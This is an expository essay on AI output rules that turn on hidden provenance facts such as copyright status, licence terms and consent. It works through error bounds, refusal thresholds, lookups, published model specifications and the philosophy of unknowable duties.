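# Output rules that depend on provenance facts a model cannot observe

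## Rules that depend on where content came from

Some rules for AI models forbid an output because of its origin. Under such a rule, a model may have to decline to reproduce a novel still in copyright, code whose licence terms the user cannot meet, a report that someone shared in confidence, or a home address that the resident never agreed to publish. The words themselves may be harmless, and the model could give the same words if their history were different.

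Wiki Law School's *Copyright Law/The Subject Matter of Copyright* includes a passage in which the American judge Learned Hand imagined a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and who, by some magic, composed it anew. Hand held that the man would be an author, and that if he copyrighted his poem, other people could not copy it, though they could still copy Keats's. The two poems would differ only in how they came about, so a reader could not tell from the text which one she was free to copy. The same problem arises in everyday cases. A press release about a company's results may be confidential on Monday evening and public on Tuesday morning without a word of it changing.

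The systems that must follow these rules are mostly large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model generates text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Further training on examples and ratings of answers turns the model into an assistant and teaches it when to refuse all or part of a request. Training can also store passages in the weights that the model can later reproduce, which researchers call memorisation. When a user asks for a chapter of a book, the model can use only the prompt, any attached material, the results of tools such as web search, and what it learned in training. If the fact that a rule depends on is not in these sources and cannot be inferred from them,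 the model has to answer without it.

### Skala's colours

Matthew Skala (2004), a computer scientist, described this problem in a widely shared essay, *What Colour are your bits?* Skala used "Colour" to mean the attributes of data that matter in intellectual property law, such as who created the data and whether they are a copy of something else. The metaphor comes from *Paranoia*, a role-playing game in which everything has a colour-coded security level and players may not touch anything above their clearance. Lawyers treat these attributes as real, but a computer has only the bits, and nobody can find the Colour by examining them.

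One of Skala's examples began as a friend's joke. The friend made an MP3 of John Cage's silent composition *4'33"* by having a software synthesiser play another piece of the right length at zero volume. Compressing a file of zeroes would have produced an identical MP3, but the friend insisted that this second file would not have been a recording of Cage's work. To a computer scientist the claim is nonsense, because there is only one file. Lawyers make claims of this form all the time. Skala noted that the US Naval Observatory publishes sunrise times with a warning that they are unsuitable for use in court. The times are accurate, but a litigant needs them from an expert witness.

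Skala applied the same distinction to Monolith, a program by the artist and programmer Jason Rohrer. It used the exclusive-or operation (⊕), which compares two files bit by bit and records a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree. Combining a song S with a public file P gives a third file, M = S ⊕ P, that looks like noise. Combining M with P again restores the song, because (S ⊕ P) ⊕ P = S. Rohrer reasoned that because M had no statistical correlation with the song, it was neither a copy nor a derivative work, and anyone could distribute it. A mailing-list post, *Copyright-Free Derivation Through Software* (2004), relayed a blog's headline verdict, "Cool Idea, Doesn't Work". On Skala's analysis, the trick fails because M was made from the song, whereas an identical file from a random number generator, which is possible in principle, would have been free of copyright.

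Skala considered two ways around the difficulty. Programmers can attach a tag that states the Colour, but the tag is just more bits, which someone can strip out or rewrite. They can also try to compute the Colour from the content, but any program that reads only the file must give identical files the same Colour, even when they have different Colours under the law. Skala found the same limit in his own field, where no test of a number can establish that a random process generated it. Careful cryptographers therefore speak of "randomly generated numbers" and avoid "random numbers". He concluded that lawyers should give up hope of having computers enforce Colour.

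*The Colour of Copyright* (2004), a reply posted on another blog within weeks, objected that colours nobody can see, unlike those in *Paranoia*, do not make a problem easier to reason about. On this account, copyright restricts what people do with bits, not whether the bits can exist, and most of it depends on two ordinary attributes, who owns a copy and who holds the copyright. Both can change while every bit stays the same, as when someone sells a computer with its software or signs over the rights to a song. Copyright status is then a function after all, but its inputs also include how someone obtained the bits and what agreements the rights holder signed. Software that gets only the bits is like a person asked to add two numbers after hearing only one. The remedy is to supply the missing information, for instance by letting the software query the Library of Congress for the current rights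 holder.

The same reply warned that software working without that information would harm rights holders, users or both. An AI model can cause these harms by giving content that the rule, applied to the true facts, forbids (a wrongful output) or by withholding content that it allows (a wrongful refusal).

Andrew Lazarus, commenting on a blog post called *Lawyers vs. Computer Scientists*, saw no reason why a digital object could not carry its own history. Another commenter replied that someone could alter the record of a Britney Spears track's origin and claim the song, but that any court would be unlikely to accept the altered record. Lazarus answered that paper histories are open to fraud too, and that digital records might be more reliable because checksums reveal whether a file has changed and public keys let anyone verify who signed it. He had a good point about tampering, but a signature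 establishes only who vouched for a record and that nobody has altered it since. The record could still be false if the signer lied or made a mistake.

So the critics did not refute Skala's central observation that the text does not determine the status, and the longer reply repeated it. His pessimism is harder to defend, because some of the missing information can easily reach the machine by another route.

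### Three kinds of provenance fact

One of Skala's readers, Tanner Swett, remarked in 2012 that there was already a word for Colour, "provenance". A provenance fact is a fact about where content came from, who holds rights in it or on what terms someone shared it. The content itself may not reveal this. Another reader, Peter Gerdes, complained in 2014 that the essay did not distinguish the causal history of the bits from what an observer knows about that history. The complaint is fair. A chemist may have a sample from the same source as a certified reference solution, but she cannot use it as one without the paperwork. Similarly, a poem may be free to copy even though the model deciding whether to reproduce it has no evidence of that.

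One kind of provenance fact is the status of a source, such as whether a book is in copyright, what licence covers a file, or whether a government has classified a document. Many rules depend on facts of this kind. For example, whether a model may recite the opening chapter of Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage* depends first on whether the novel is still in copyright where the rule applies.

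The *causal history of the output* matters where a rule forbids copying but permits independent creation, as in a dispute over software licences in March 2026. Dan Blanchard, who maintains chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text, released a complete rewrite made with Anthropic's model Claude. Earlier versions carried the LGPL, which requires anyone who modifies the code to release the result on the same terms. Blanchard put the new version under the more permissive MIT licence. LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, reported that chardet's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected. He argued that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code, so this was not a "clean room" rewrite, in which the people who write the new program have never seen the old one. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard published transcript evidence of each time Claude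 touched the old codebase, and conceded that "Claude already knows chardet".

Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, disagreed with Pilgrim. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Fontana saw no basis for requiring the LGPL because, to his knowledge, nobody had identified expression from the earlier versions that survived in the new one. The new code alone is not enough to check either argument. Fontana's requires comparing it with the old code. Pilgrim's was about what the makers had seen, so checking it requires a record of who, or what, had read the old code. Pilgrim's question is awkward when a language model does the rewrite, because the model's training may already have included the original.

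Rules about confidentiality and personal data depend on the relation between the information, the person or organisation it concerns, and the recipient. Suppose an assistant inside a company holds next quarter's sales forecast and may give the figures to the finance director but not to a contractor. The model then needs information about who is asking and what clearance that person has, as well as the status of the document. With personal data the missing fact is often consent. A mobile number painted on a plumber's van looks like one that a patient gives to a clinic. Skala's example was a photograph of two people having sex, which does not show whether either of them agreed to the picture. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, starts from such relations.

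One document can raise several of these questions at once. A leaked memo may be copyrighted and confidential, and may name employees who never expected outsiders to read about them.

### Copyright in outline

A text reveals little about its own copyright status, partly because protection is automatic. In the United States, it begins when the author fixes an original work in tangible form, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics* explains, and since 1 March 1989 it has not required a copyright notice. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protection must not depend on any formality, which WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention* lists as a basic principle. The absence of a © on a recent text is therefore no evidence that the text is free of copyright. On an American work from before March 1989, it may mean that the work fell into the public domain, where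 no copyright protects it, so a reader needs to know the date to interpret a missing notice.

Some uses of a work in copyright need no permission, because copyright does not cover ideas, titles or short phrases, and the American doctrine of fair use permits some unlicensed copying.

Independent creation is lawful, as Hand assumed in his example. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyrightable Authorship* (2021), two authors may each register works that are "similar or even identical" if neither copied expression from the other. The Office generally accepts an applicant's statement that a work is independent and usually does not compare it with works already registered, so even the official record of authorship rests largely on what applicants report.

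Copyright also ends, and the date depends on facts outside the text. For works created since 1978, the general American term is the author's life plus 70 years. If an employee wrote the text as part of the job, the employer counts as the author and the term is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter. Works published before 1978 can have up to 95 years from publication. That period ran out for works from 1930 on 1 January 2026 (Treisman, 2025, *The cultural works becoming public domain in 2026*). Jenkins and Boyle, in *Public Domain Day 2026*, count Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage* and William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* among the thousands of works that entered the public domain that day. The text of both novels stayed the same, but a model that refused to recite a chapter to an American reader on 31 December 2025 because the book was in copyright would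 have had to drop that reason a day later.

Jenkins and Boyle describe only American law, and there is no worldwide copyright. The Public Domain Review's *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2027?* sets out the main rules elsewhere. Some countries, including China, protect works for the author's life plus 50 years. Christie died in 1976, so her books enter the public domain there on 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom and most of the European Union protect works for the author's life plus 70 years, which keeps her books in copyright there until the start of 2047. In December 2026, a Christie novel from 1930 is therefore in the public domain in the United States but still in copyright in China and the United Kingdom.

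A text can also leave the public domain. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a 1990s statute automatically restored copyright in certain foreign works that had been in the public domain in the United States.

### Facts a model can infer, look up or never reach

A hidden provenance fact matters less when the model can infer it. Asked for a page of *A Tale of Two Cities*, a model can recognise the novel, recall from training that Dickens published it in 1859, and conclude that any copyright term that could have applied has expired. The inference can still go wrong when a work has several editions. Jenkins and Boyle list Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents* among the works of 1930, but they specify the original German, and an English translation has its own dates. For works close to the copyright cut-off, the model also needs to know today's date, which it cannot have learned in training.

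Other facts are *retrievable*, meaning the model cannot work them out but could establish them with a lookup (a search or database query made while answering). For example, copyright in an American novel published in 1950 lasted 28 years unless someone registered a renewal, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. A renewed novel is protected until the end of 2045, while protection for the others lapsed in 1978. Two novels from the same publisher and the same month can differ in this, so the model needs the renewal records and cannot rely on the title, author and year. Other copyright records are less complete. Registration is optional, and a transfer of copyright is valid even if nobody records it with the Office, so a search can return a former owner or nothing.

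Some facts are *unreachable* because no record that the model can consult contains them. A familiar example in copyright is the ownership of an orphan work, whose owner a prospective user cannot identify or locate. A composer may not know whether she once heard the tune that hers resembles, and nobody else may know either. Which facts are unreachable depends on the setting. The same model can check who may read a company's sales forecast when it has access to the company's permission system, but not when it runs on a public website.

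A model often cannot verify permission to reproduce a text, even when the permission is real. American law requires a written agreement for an exclusive transfer of rights but not for a non-exclusive one, so a novelist can give a friend permission to reprint a chapter just by saying yes. If the friend then mentions this permission when asking a model to reproduce the chapter, the claim is true, but no database will confirm it. Another user could type the same request without having permission, so a model that gives both users the same answer will be wrong about one of them.

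## How many errors are unavoidable when the deciding fact is hidden

Statisticians have long studied how well anyone can tell two situations apart from limited evidence. Their results quantify the errors a model cannot avoid when its observation, meaning all the information it has when it answers, does not determine a provenance fact.

### Two cases with the same observation

Suppose the novelist's friend, who has permission to reprint a chapter, and a stranger, who doesn't, type the same request. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answer may vary between tries, but the probability of each answer depends only on what the model observes, which is the same in both cases. Let g be the probability that it gives the chapter. It then commits a wrongful output with the stranger with probability g and a wrongful refusal with the friend with probability 1 − g. These add up to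 1 whatever g is, so further training or a better-worded instruction can change g but not the sum. For example, a model that always refuses is wrong about the friend every time, and one that gives the chapter half the time is wrong about each of them half the time.

### When the observations only overlap

Forbidden and permitted cases usually look a little different on the whole, even if some of them look the same. Write F(x) for the share of forbidden cases that produce the observation x, and A(x) for the share of permitted (allowed) cases that produce it. If the model gives the content with probability g(x) when it observes x, then x adds F(x)g(x) to the rate of wrongful outputs on forbidden cases and A(x)(1 − g(x)) to the rate of wrongful refusals on permitted ones. Together these two amounts are a weighted average of F(x) and A(x), so they cannot come to less than the smaller of the two.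 Adding up over all observations gives the general bound:

wrongful-output rate + wrongful-refusal rate ≥ Σ min(F(x), A(x)) = 1 − TV(F, A)

TV is the *total variation distance*, which measures how different the two kinds of case look. To calculate it, we take the observations that are more common among permitted cases than among forbidden ones, then subtract the share of forbidden cases that produce one of them from the share of permitted cases that do. It is 0 if both kinds of case produce every observation equally often, and 1 if they have no observation in common.

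Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, prove this bound for any test that chooses between two hypotheses. They also show that choosing whichever hypothesis makes the observation more likely achieves the bound.

In this numerical example, users ask for chapters of mid-century American novels, and the only clue to copyright status is how well known the author is. The shares are invented.

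| Observation | Share of forbidden cases | Share of permitted cases | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known author | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Little-known author | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| No author named | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The smaller shares add up to 70%, and the total variation distance is 30% (60% − 30%, from the little-known authors). The model does best by refusing for well-known authors and complying for little-known ones. It then wrongly refuses 20% of permitted cases and wrongly answers 30% of forbidden ones. Requests that name no author add another 20 percentage points to the first rate if the model refuses them, or to the second if it answers them. A model that ignored the clue would have error rates adding up to 100%, so the clue lowers the total by 30 percentage points.

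### Choosing which error to make

The bound treats the two error rates as equally bad and ignores how often each kind of case comes up. A developer may care about both. Let a be the cost of a wrongful output and b the cost of a wrongful refusal. Let p be the probability, given the observation, that the content is protected, which here means that the rule forbids the model to give it. Giving the content then costs ap on average and refusing costs b(1 − p). Giving is cheaper when ap < b(1 − p), which rearranges to

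p < b/(a + b)

If a wrongful output is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal (a = 5, b = 1), the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. A model that follows this policy refuses even when it is 80% sure that the content is free to copy.

The policy is a form of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the penalty-based model of a classifier that may abstain when uncertain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-label version. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention, the classifier should choose a label only when that label's probability is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the probability must be above 80%.

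Chow's classifier incurs a loss for every abstention, whereas a model incurs none for refusing to give protected content, but the two problems are equivalent. Adding b to the loss for both actions whenever the content is protected does not change which action has the lower loss, because both losses go up by the same amount. Refusing then has a loss of b in every case and a wrongful output has a loss of a + b, so Chow's rule applies, and the highest acceptable probability of error is b/(a + b).

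Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to testing language models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they argued that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing, and proposed telling the model the penalty for a mistake. In the scoring that *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so answering scores at least as well on average as abstaining when the answer is correct with probability at least t. At t = 5/6, a wrong answer loses five points, which matches the penalties above.

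The values of a and b cannot be derived mathematically, and a publisher and a student would probably disagree about them. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, but under 5% if a wrongful output is 20 times worse than the other error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper from Kalai's team, conceded that penalties reflecting real harms would be ideal but are impractical, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users.

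*Classification with Rejection* points out that it only matters which side of the threshold p falls on, so a model does not need a precise value. With a threshold of 16.7%, the model should refuse whether p is 30% or 90%. But near the threshold, a small error in the estimate can reverse the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

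### A thousand requests that look alike

Suppose 1,000 requests look the same to a model and 700 of them are for protected content, so p is 70% for each one. The penalties are again a = 5 and b = 1. The model can refuse every request, or it can use a lookup and provide whatever the lookup does not flag as protected.

| Policy | Wrongful outputs | Wrongful refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
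| Give everything | 700 | 0 | 3,500 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Follow a lookup that is right 90% of the time | 70 | 30 | 380 |
| Follow a lookup that is right 95% of the time | 35 | 15 | 190 |

If a lookup is right 90% of the time, for protected and unprotected items alike, the model does better to ignore it and refuse everything. The lookup misses 70 of the 700 protected items and correctly clears 270 of the 300 others. That leaves 340 unflagged items, of which 20.6% are protected, above the 16.7% threshold for refusal. With a lookup that is right 95% of the time, only 35 of the 320 unflagged items (10.9%) are protected, and following it reduces the weighted error total from 300 to 190. The break-even accuracy is about 92.1%.

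The same result follows from odds. Before the lookup, the odds that an item is protected are 7 to 3, and the threshold of 1/6 corresponds to odds of 1 to 5. To lower the odds that far, a clue must be at least 35/3, or about 11.7, times as common among unprotected items as among protected ones. The absence of a flag is only 9 times as common with the 90% lookup (90% against 10%), but 19 times as common with the 95% lookup.

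Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to a lookup's value. In this example, a lookup that catches 98% of protected items but clears only 80% of the others is right 92.6% of the time. It leads to 14 wrongful outputs and 60 wrongful refusals, for a total penalty of 130, which is lower than the 95% lookup's. Swapping the two percentages would raise the total penalty to 706.

If the lookup takes time or money, the best policy has three zones, much like Chow's rule for two labels. Suppose the lookup is always right and adds a loss of 0.1 per request. To minimize expected loss, the model should give the content without checking when p is below 2%, refuse without checking when p is above 90%, and check in between. Checking all 1,000 requests would bring a total loss of 100.

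For many American books, the share still in copyright is probably well below 70%. The University of California (2022) cites a New York Public Library estimate that rights holders renewed only 25% of the 642,000 works registered between 1923 and 1963, so about 480,000 may be in the public domain. If p were 25% for each of 1,000 such books, refusing every request would give a total loss of 750, and granting every request would give 1,250. With these losses and no other information, a model should therefore refuse every request, although three in four refusals would be wrong.

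HathiTrust, a digital library, has a similar problem. According to the University of California, hundreds of thousands of its books are probably in the public domain but remain closed to readers because checking each one takes too much work. Reviewers open them gradually. HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* (2025) reports that in 2024 they opened 27,000 items and found another 5,700 still in copyright.

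### Whether real requests carry enough clues

People who want a chapter usually name the book, and from the title a model may recall the author, the date and something about the publisher. The objection that requests like these are artificial is therefore right in many cases, such as Dickens, where the date alone is enough to decide.

Several weak clues together can reduce the unavoidable errors. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, applied the total-variation bound to another provenance fact, whether a person or a machine wrote a text. If the distance between human and machine writing is 0.1, even the best detector's false-alarm and miss rates add up to 90% on a single text. With many independent texts from the same account, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided the two kinds of writing differ at all. In the example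 of the 1,000 requests, three independent clues would be enough if each were three times as common among unprotected items, because together they would multiply the odds that an item is unprotected by 27.

But clues about a book are seldom independent. An obscure author, a small publisher and a short print run tend to go together, so the second and third clues add little to the first. Ten more pages of the same novel provide no further evidence of whether anyone renewed its copyright.

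Good clues can also be wrong. Karle-Zenith, who described HathiTrust's reviews in Library Journal's *HathiTrust's Copyright Detectives*, said that rights holders seemed to renew literature and textbooks more often than other works. But the reviewers found that Gore Vidal's 1952 novel *The Judgment of Paris* and a 1947 textbook with some of Maurice Sendak's first published artwork were both in the public domain. A model that followed the clue would wrongly refuse both books, though the clue may still be worth following on average. A missing renewal is not conclusive either, as the New York Public Library's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) notes. An unrenewed book may, for instance, contain illustrations that are still in copyright.

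With software, information about where code came from has often been lost before the code reaches a model. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, traced direct copying between projects across nearly all open-source software. Only 2.43% of the reuse they found was discoverable from projects' declared dependencies. They found a potential risk of breaching a licence in 39.4% of project combinations, but this is not a count of violations because it includes many cases where the licence was missing or unclear. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) found that developers seldom recorded where a copied file came from when they added it to a project.

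The licence that a project displays is only weak evidence of the licences that cover its code. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite an earlier study of GitHub which found that, in about half of the projects, the main licence did not reflect all the licences inside. *A Study of Potential Code Borrowing and License Violations in Java Projects* (2020) describes earlier research that found files in two packages that were identical except for the licence in the header. If a user pastes such a file into a prompt without its header, the model cannot tell from the code which package it came from.

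Models sometimes repeat existing text even when the request doesn't refer to any. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google ordinary tasks such as writing a travel blog post or a tutorial. They searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters. Such matches made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. The longest match came from a request for a tutorial on setting up an Nginx web server, and nothing in that request indicated that the answer would repeat existing text.

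Most of this overlap would not break a copyright rule. Many 50-character matches are stock phrases, and only about 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters or more. About one answer in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000 characters. In those rare cases, the request gives no clue to the passage's provenance, so any clue has to come from the model's memory of the source, and a model can store a passage without storing its author or terms of use.

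### What greater capability changes

A more capable model can infer more from the same clues. It might recognise an unattributed paragraph, or notice that a supposedly Victorian text is a modern translation. Better inference brings the model's error rates closer to the lower bound. A larger model may also have learned more in training, including the renewal history of particular books. Such knowledge lowers the bound itself, because what a model learned in training is part of its observation.

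Neither advantage helps with a fact that has left no trace in the observation. The data processing inequality, a theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues use in their argument, implies that no computation on the observations can increase the total variation distance between the two kinds of case. A model's reasoning is such a computation, however long the model thinks. For example, nobody can work out from the text of a 1950 novel whether someone filed a renewal form in 1978. A model that searches the renewal records can find out, because the search result adds to its observation.

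A model also has to act on its estimate of p, and a threshold in the prompt does not guarantee that it will. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes that a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, with the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have made the models more cautious. In a separate test, the models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. So their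 caution came mainly from the prompt's wording.

Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining, much as following the 90% lookup is worse than refusing everything. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when Google's Gemma 3 27B weighed its own confidence against a threshold in its instructions, a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset only about 0.66 of a point in the threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence stayed steady as the penalty for mistakes rose, but they kept answering questions they should have declined. These experiments all used factual questions, and models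 might handle provenance differently. Still, a developer who writes "refuse if the probability of copyright is above 16.7%" into a prompt has little reason to expect a model to apply that figure accurately.

### Asking the user

A model that lacks a fact can also ask for it. The user may know whether the novelist gave permission or which package a file came from, and the reply becomes part of what the model observes. How much the reply helps depends on how differently users answer in forbidden and permitted cases.

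In the example of 1,000 requests, the model could ask each user whether the content is free to copy. All 300 users with unprotected content truthfully say yes, and a fraction L of the other 700 also say yes because they are lying or mistaken. If the model believes everyone who says yes, it makes 700L wrongful outputs. Each counts five times as much as a wrongful refusal, so the total loss is 3,500L. Refusing everyone gives a loss of 300, so believing users is better only if L is under about 8.6%, or fewer than 60 of the 700 users.

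Honest mistakes alone can push L above that level, since few readers know whether anyone renewed the copyright in a 1950 novel. Asking about something the user did or agreed to, such as whether she wrote the text, avoids this problem but still depends on her honesty. Users can also learn which answer gets them the chapter. If they all say yes, L is 1 and the model again has 1,000 requests it cannot tell apart.

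## Writing a rule that a model can follow without the fact

When honest and dishonest users make the same claim, the rule's drafter can't help the model tell them apart, but can choose which errors it makes. The drafter has five main options. The rule can state the true condition and leave the model to estimate whether it holds. It can use a visible proxy, such as a word limit on quotations. It can tell the model to presume that the fact holds, or that it doesn't. It can impose a duty only after someone gives notice, or it can send doubtful cases to a lookup or a person.

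Some AI developers publish rules like these in *model specifications*, documents that describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing these documents.

### Published rules and the missing fact

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model to respect creators and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override this rule. Its example is a request for a song's lyrics, with placeholders for the title and artist. The approved reply declines to provide the full lyrics and offers to analyse the song's themes.

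The heading above this example describes the song as "not in the public domain", but the user's request doesn't include that deciding fact. When a request gives a real title, the model may know whether the song is protected, as it would for a current hit or for "Greensleeves". The example shows what to do once the model knows that a song is protected, but not what to do when it can't date the song.

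OpenAI has since revised the document. The edition of 29 October 2026 reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged from the previous edition. He complained that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older lyrics example has the same weakness. A harder example would involve a song from about 1930 whose exact date the model didn't know.

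OpenAI's other example under the creators' rule is a news article behind a paywall. Both examples go back to the first edition, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that edition, objected that they differ in an important way. It noted that the full lyrics of "Ghostbusters" had taken seconds to find on an open website, whereas the article was closed to people who hadn't paid. The difference may affect how much harm a copy does, but a text's free availability is weak evidence that copying it is allowed. The website may have a licence that the model's developer lacks, or it may be infringing copyright itself.

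OpenAI requires the model to withhold private information even if it is somewhere online, and says that whether information is private "depends in part on context". In one example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and gets the office number, then asks for her personal mobile number and gets a refusal. This case is easier than the song because the user says which kind of number he wants.

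Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgement. Because Claude usually can't verify what people tell it about themselves, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and grant others even if most senders mean badly, because little harm could result. A model can treat an undated poem the same way by imagining all the poems that fit what it knows.

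Developers also give models more specific rules in a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps, but in 2025 it left out the instructions for tools such as web search. Simon Willison discussed a leaked copy of these in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025). They limited Claude to one quotation from search results per answer, of fewer than 15 words, and banned song lyrics. If a user asked whether an answer was fair use, Claude had to define the term and say that it couldn't decide because it wasn't a lawyer. Claude could apply the quotation limit by counting words, without judging whether the quotation was fair use.

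### What a duty depends on

Suppose a model recites a poem because everything about it suggests it was written in the 1890s, but the poem is actually a skilful imitation from 1950 that is still in copyright. Whether the model broke a rule against reciting protected poems depends on whether the rule is about the facts, the model's beliefs or the evidence it had. Moral philosophers disagree about which of these three determines a person's duties.

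Roy Sorensen argued in "Unknowable Obligations" (1995) that people can have duties they cannot identify. He imagined someone facing two buttons, one that will destroy the city of Greensboro and one that will save it, with nothing to indicate which is which. Sorensen held that this person ought to push the button that saves the city. If she guesses wrong, she has failed in her duty, though few people would blame her.

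American copyright law similarly treats infringement as *strict liability*, so a person who copies a protected work without permission or an exception infringes even if she had every reason to think it was free. Her innocence may only reduce what she pays. The minimum award of statutory damages, which a rights holder can claim without proving a loss, is normally $750 per work, but a court may lower it to $200 for an innocent infringer. The law applies this standard to people and companies, and a drafter can apply it to a model.

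A duty that depends on the facts can be useless as guidance. Frank Jackson showed this with a medical case in "Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection" (1991). A doctor can choose between three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, but she knows that A isn't the best drug, so a duty to prescribe whichever drug is in fact best would forbid the only sensible choice.

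Looking up whether a poem is protected has the same structure as choosing drug A. The ideal response is to recite the poem immediately if it is free to copy and to decline immediately if it is protected. Searching first causes a needless delay in either case, and the model knows this before it starts. Searching can still be right, because the model doesn't know whether the poem is protected.

Jackson concluded that what a person ought to do depends on the probabilities she assigns at the time. Laws that require knowledge also depend on the person's state of mind. For example, copyright infringement is a crime in the United States only if it is wilful. Such a standard can reward ignorance. Courts partly address this problem by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. A developer who judged a model only by its own beliefs would have to pass a model that was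 confidently wrong about the date of every poem.

Michael Zimmerman avoids this problem by making duties depend on the evidence available to the person. He had once held that they depend on the facts, but Jackson's case changed his mind. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), he argued that a conscientious doctor would prescribe drug A, and that a conscientious person doesn't do what she is sure is wrong. He concluded that the fact-based view is mistaken, because it implies that the doctor would be sure that prescribing A was wrong. In "In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation" (2010), Peter Graham rejected the premise about conscientious people, arguing that such a person may knowingly commit a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a far worse one.

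The evidence-based view also has a counterpart in the American trade-secrets statute, under which someone who acquires a secret can be liable if she knew or had "reason to know" that it came to her by improper means. By the same standard, a confidentiality stamp on page one of a file might count as evidence available to a model that read only page three. The standard therefore depends on what evidence counts as available. A drafter could reasonably hold a model responsible for what one search would have revealed if it had a search tool and didn't use it, but it would be strange to hold a model without the tool to the same standard.

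A drafter can use the facts for one purpose and the evidence for another without settling the philosophical dispute. The facts determine whether an output was wrongful, which the developer needs to know to count errors and compensate people. The model's instructions, however, have to refer to things it can observe or find out. If a model follows good instructions and still recites a protected poem, the developer should record an error, but the remedy may be a better lookup rather than more training in caution.

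### One poem with two possible dates

A user in the United States asks a model for the full text of a 12-line poem. The model memorised it from a web page that gave a title and the poet's initials but no date, and the style fits any year from 1900 to 1950. The poem is now in the public domain if a magazine published it in 1924, but it is protected until the end of 2036 if it first appeared in a 1941 collection and the publisher renewed the copyright.

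The simplest draft states the actual condition: "Do not reproduce the full text of a poem that is in copyright." Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a poem is in copyright. The rule doesn't specify how sure the model has to be, so it might recite the poem because copyright is less likely than not, or refuse because 40% is well above the 16.7% threshold in the earlier example. Another model could reach a different estimate from the same clues.

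This draft needs no amendment when another year's books enter the public domain, and a model with more information about publishing history will apply it more accurately. It also makes the purpose of the rule clear, so a model that can recall that William Blake published "The Tyger" in 1794 has no reason to withhold the poem. However, a user can't tell in advance what the model will do with an obscure poem, and an auditor can't check the answer without researching the publication date.

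### Limits on length

A proxy avoids the question of dates. If the rule is "Quote no more than two lines of any poem", the user gets two lines and perhaps a summary, whether the poem dates from 1924 or 1941. Anyone can check the answer by counting lines. But if the poem is from 1924, the model has wrongly withheld ten lines. It would also have to withhold most of "The Tyger", which it knows is in the public domain.

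A limit can also allow too much. Ezra Pound's "In a Station of the Metro" has two lines and 14 words, so the whole poem would fit within either this rule or a 15-word limit. Pound published it in 1913, and it is free to copy in the United States, but a living poet could write one just as short.

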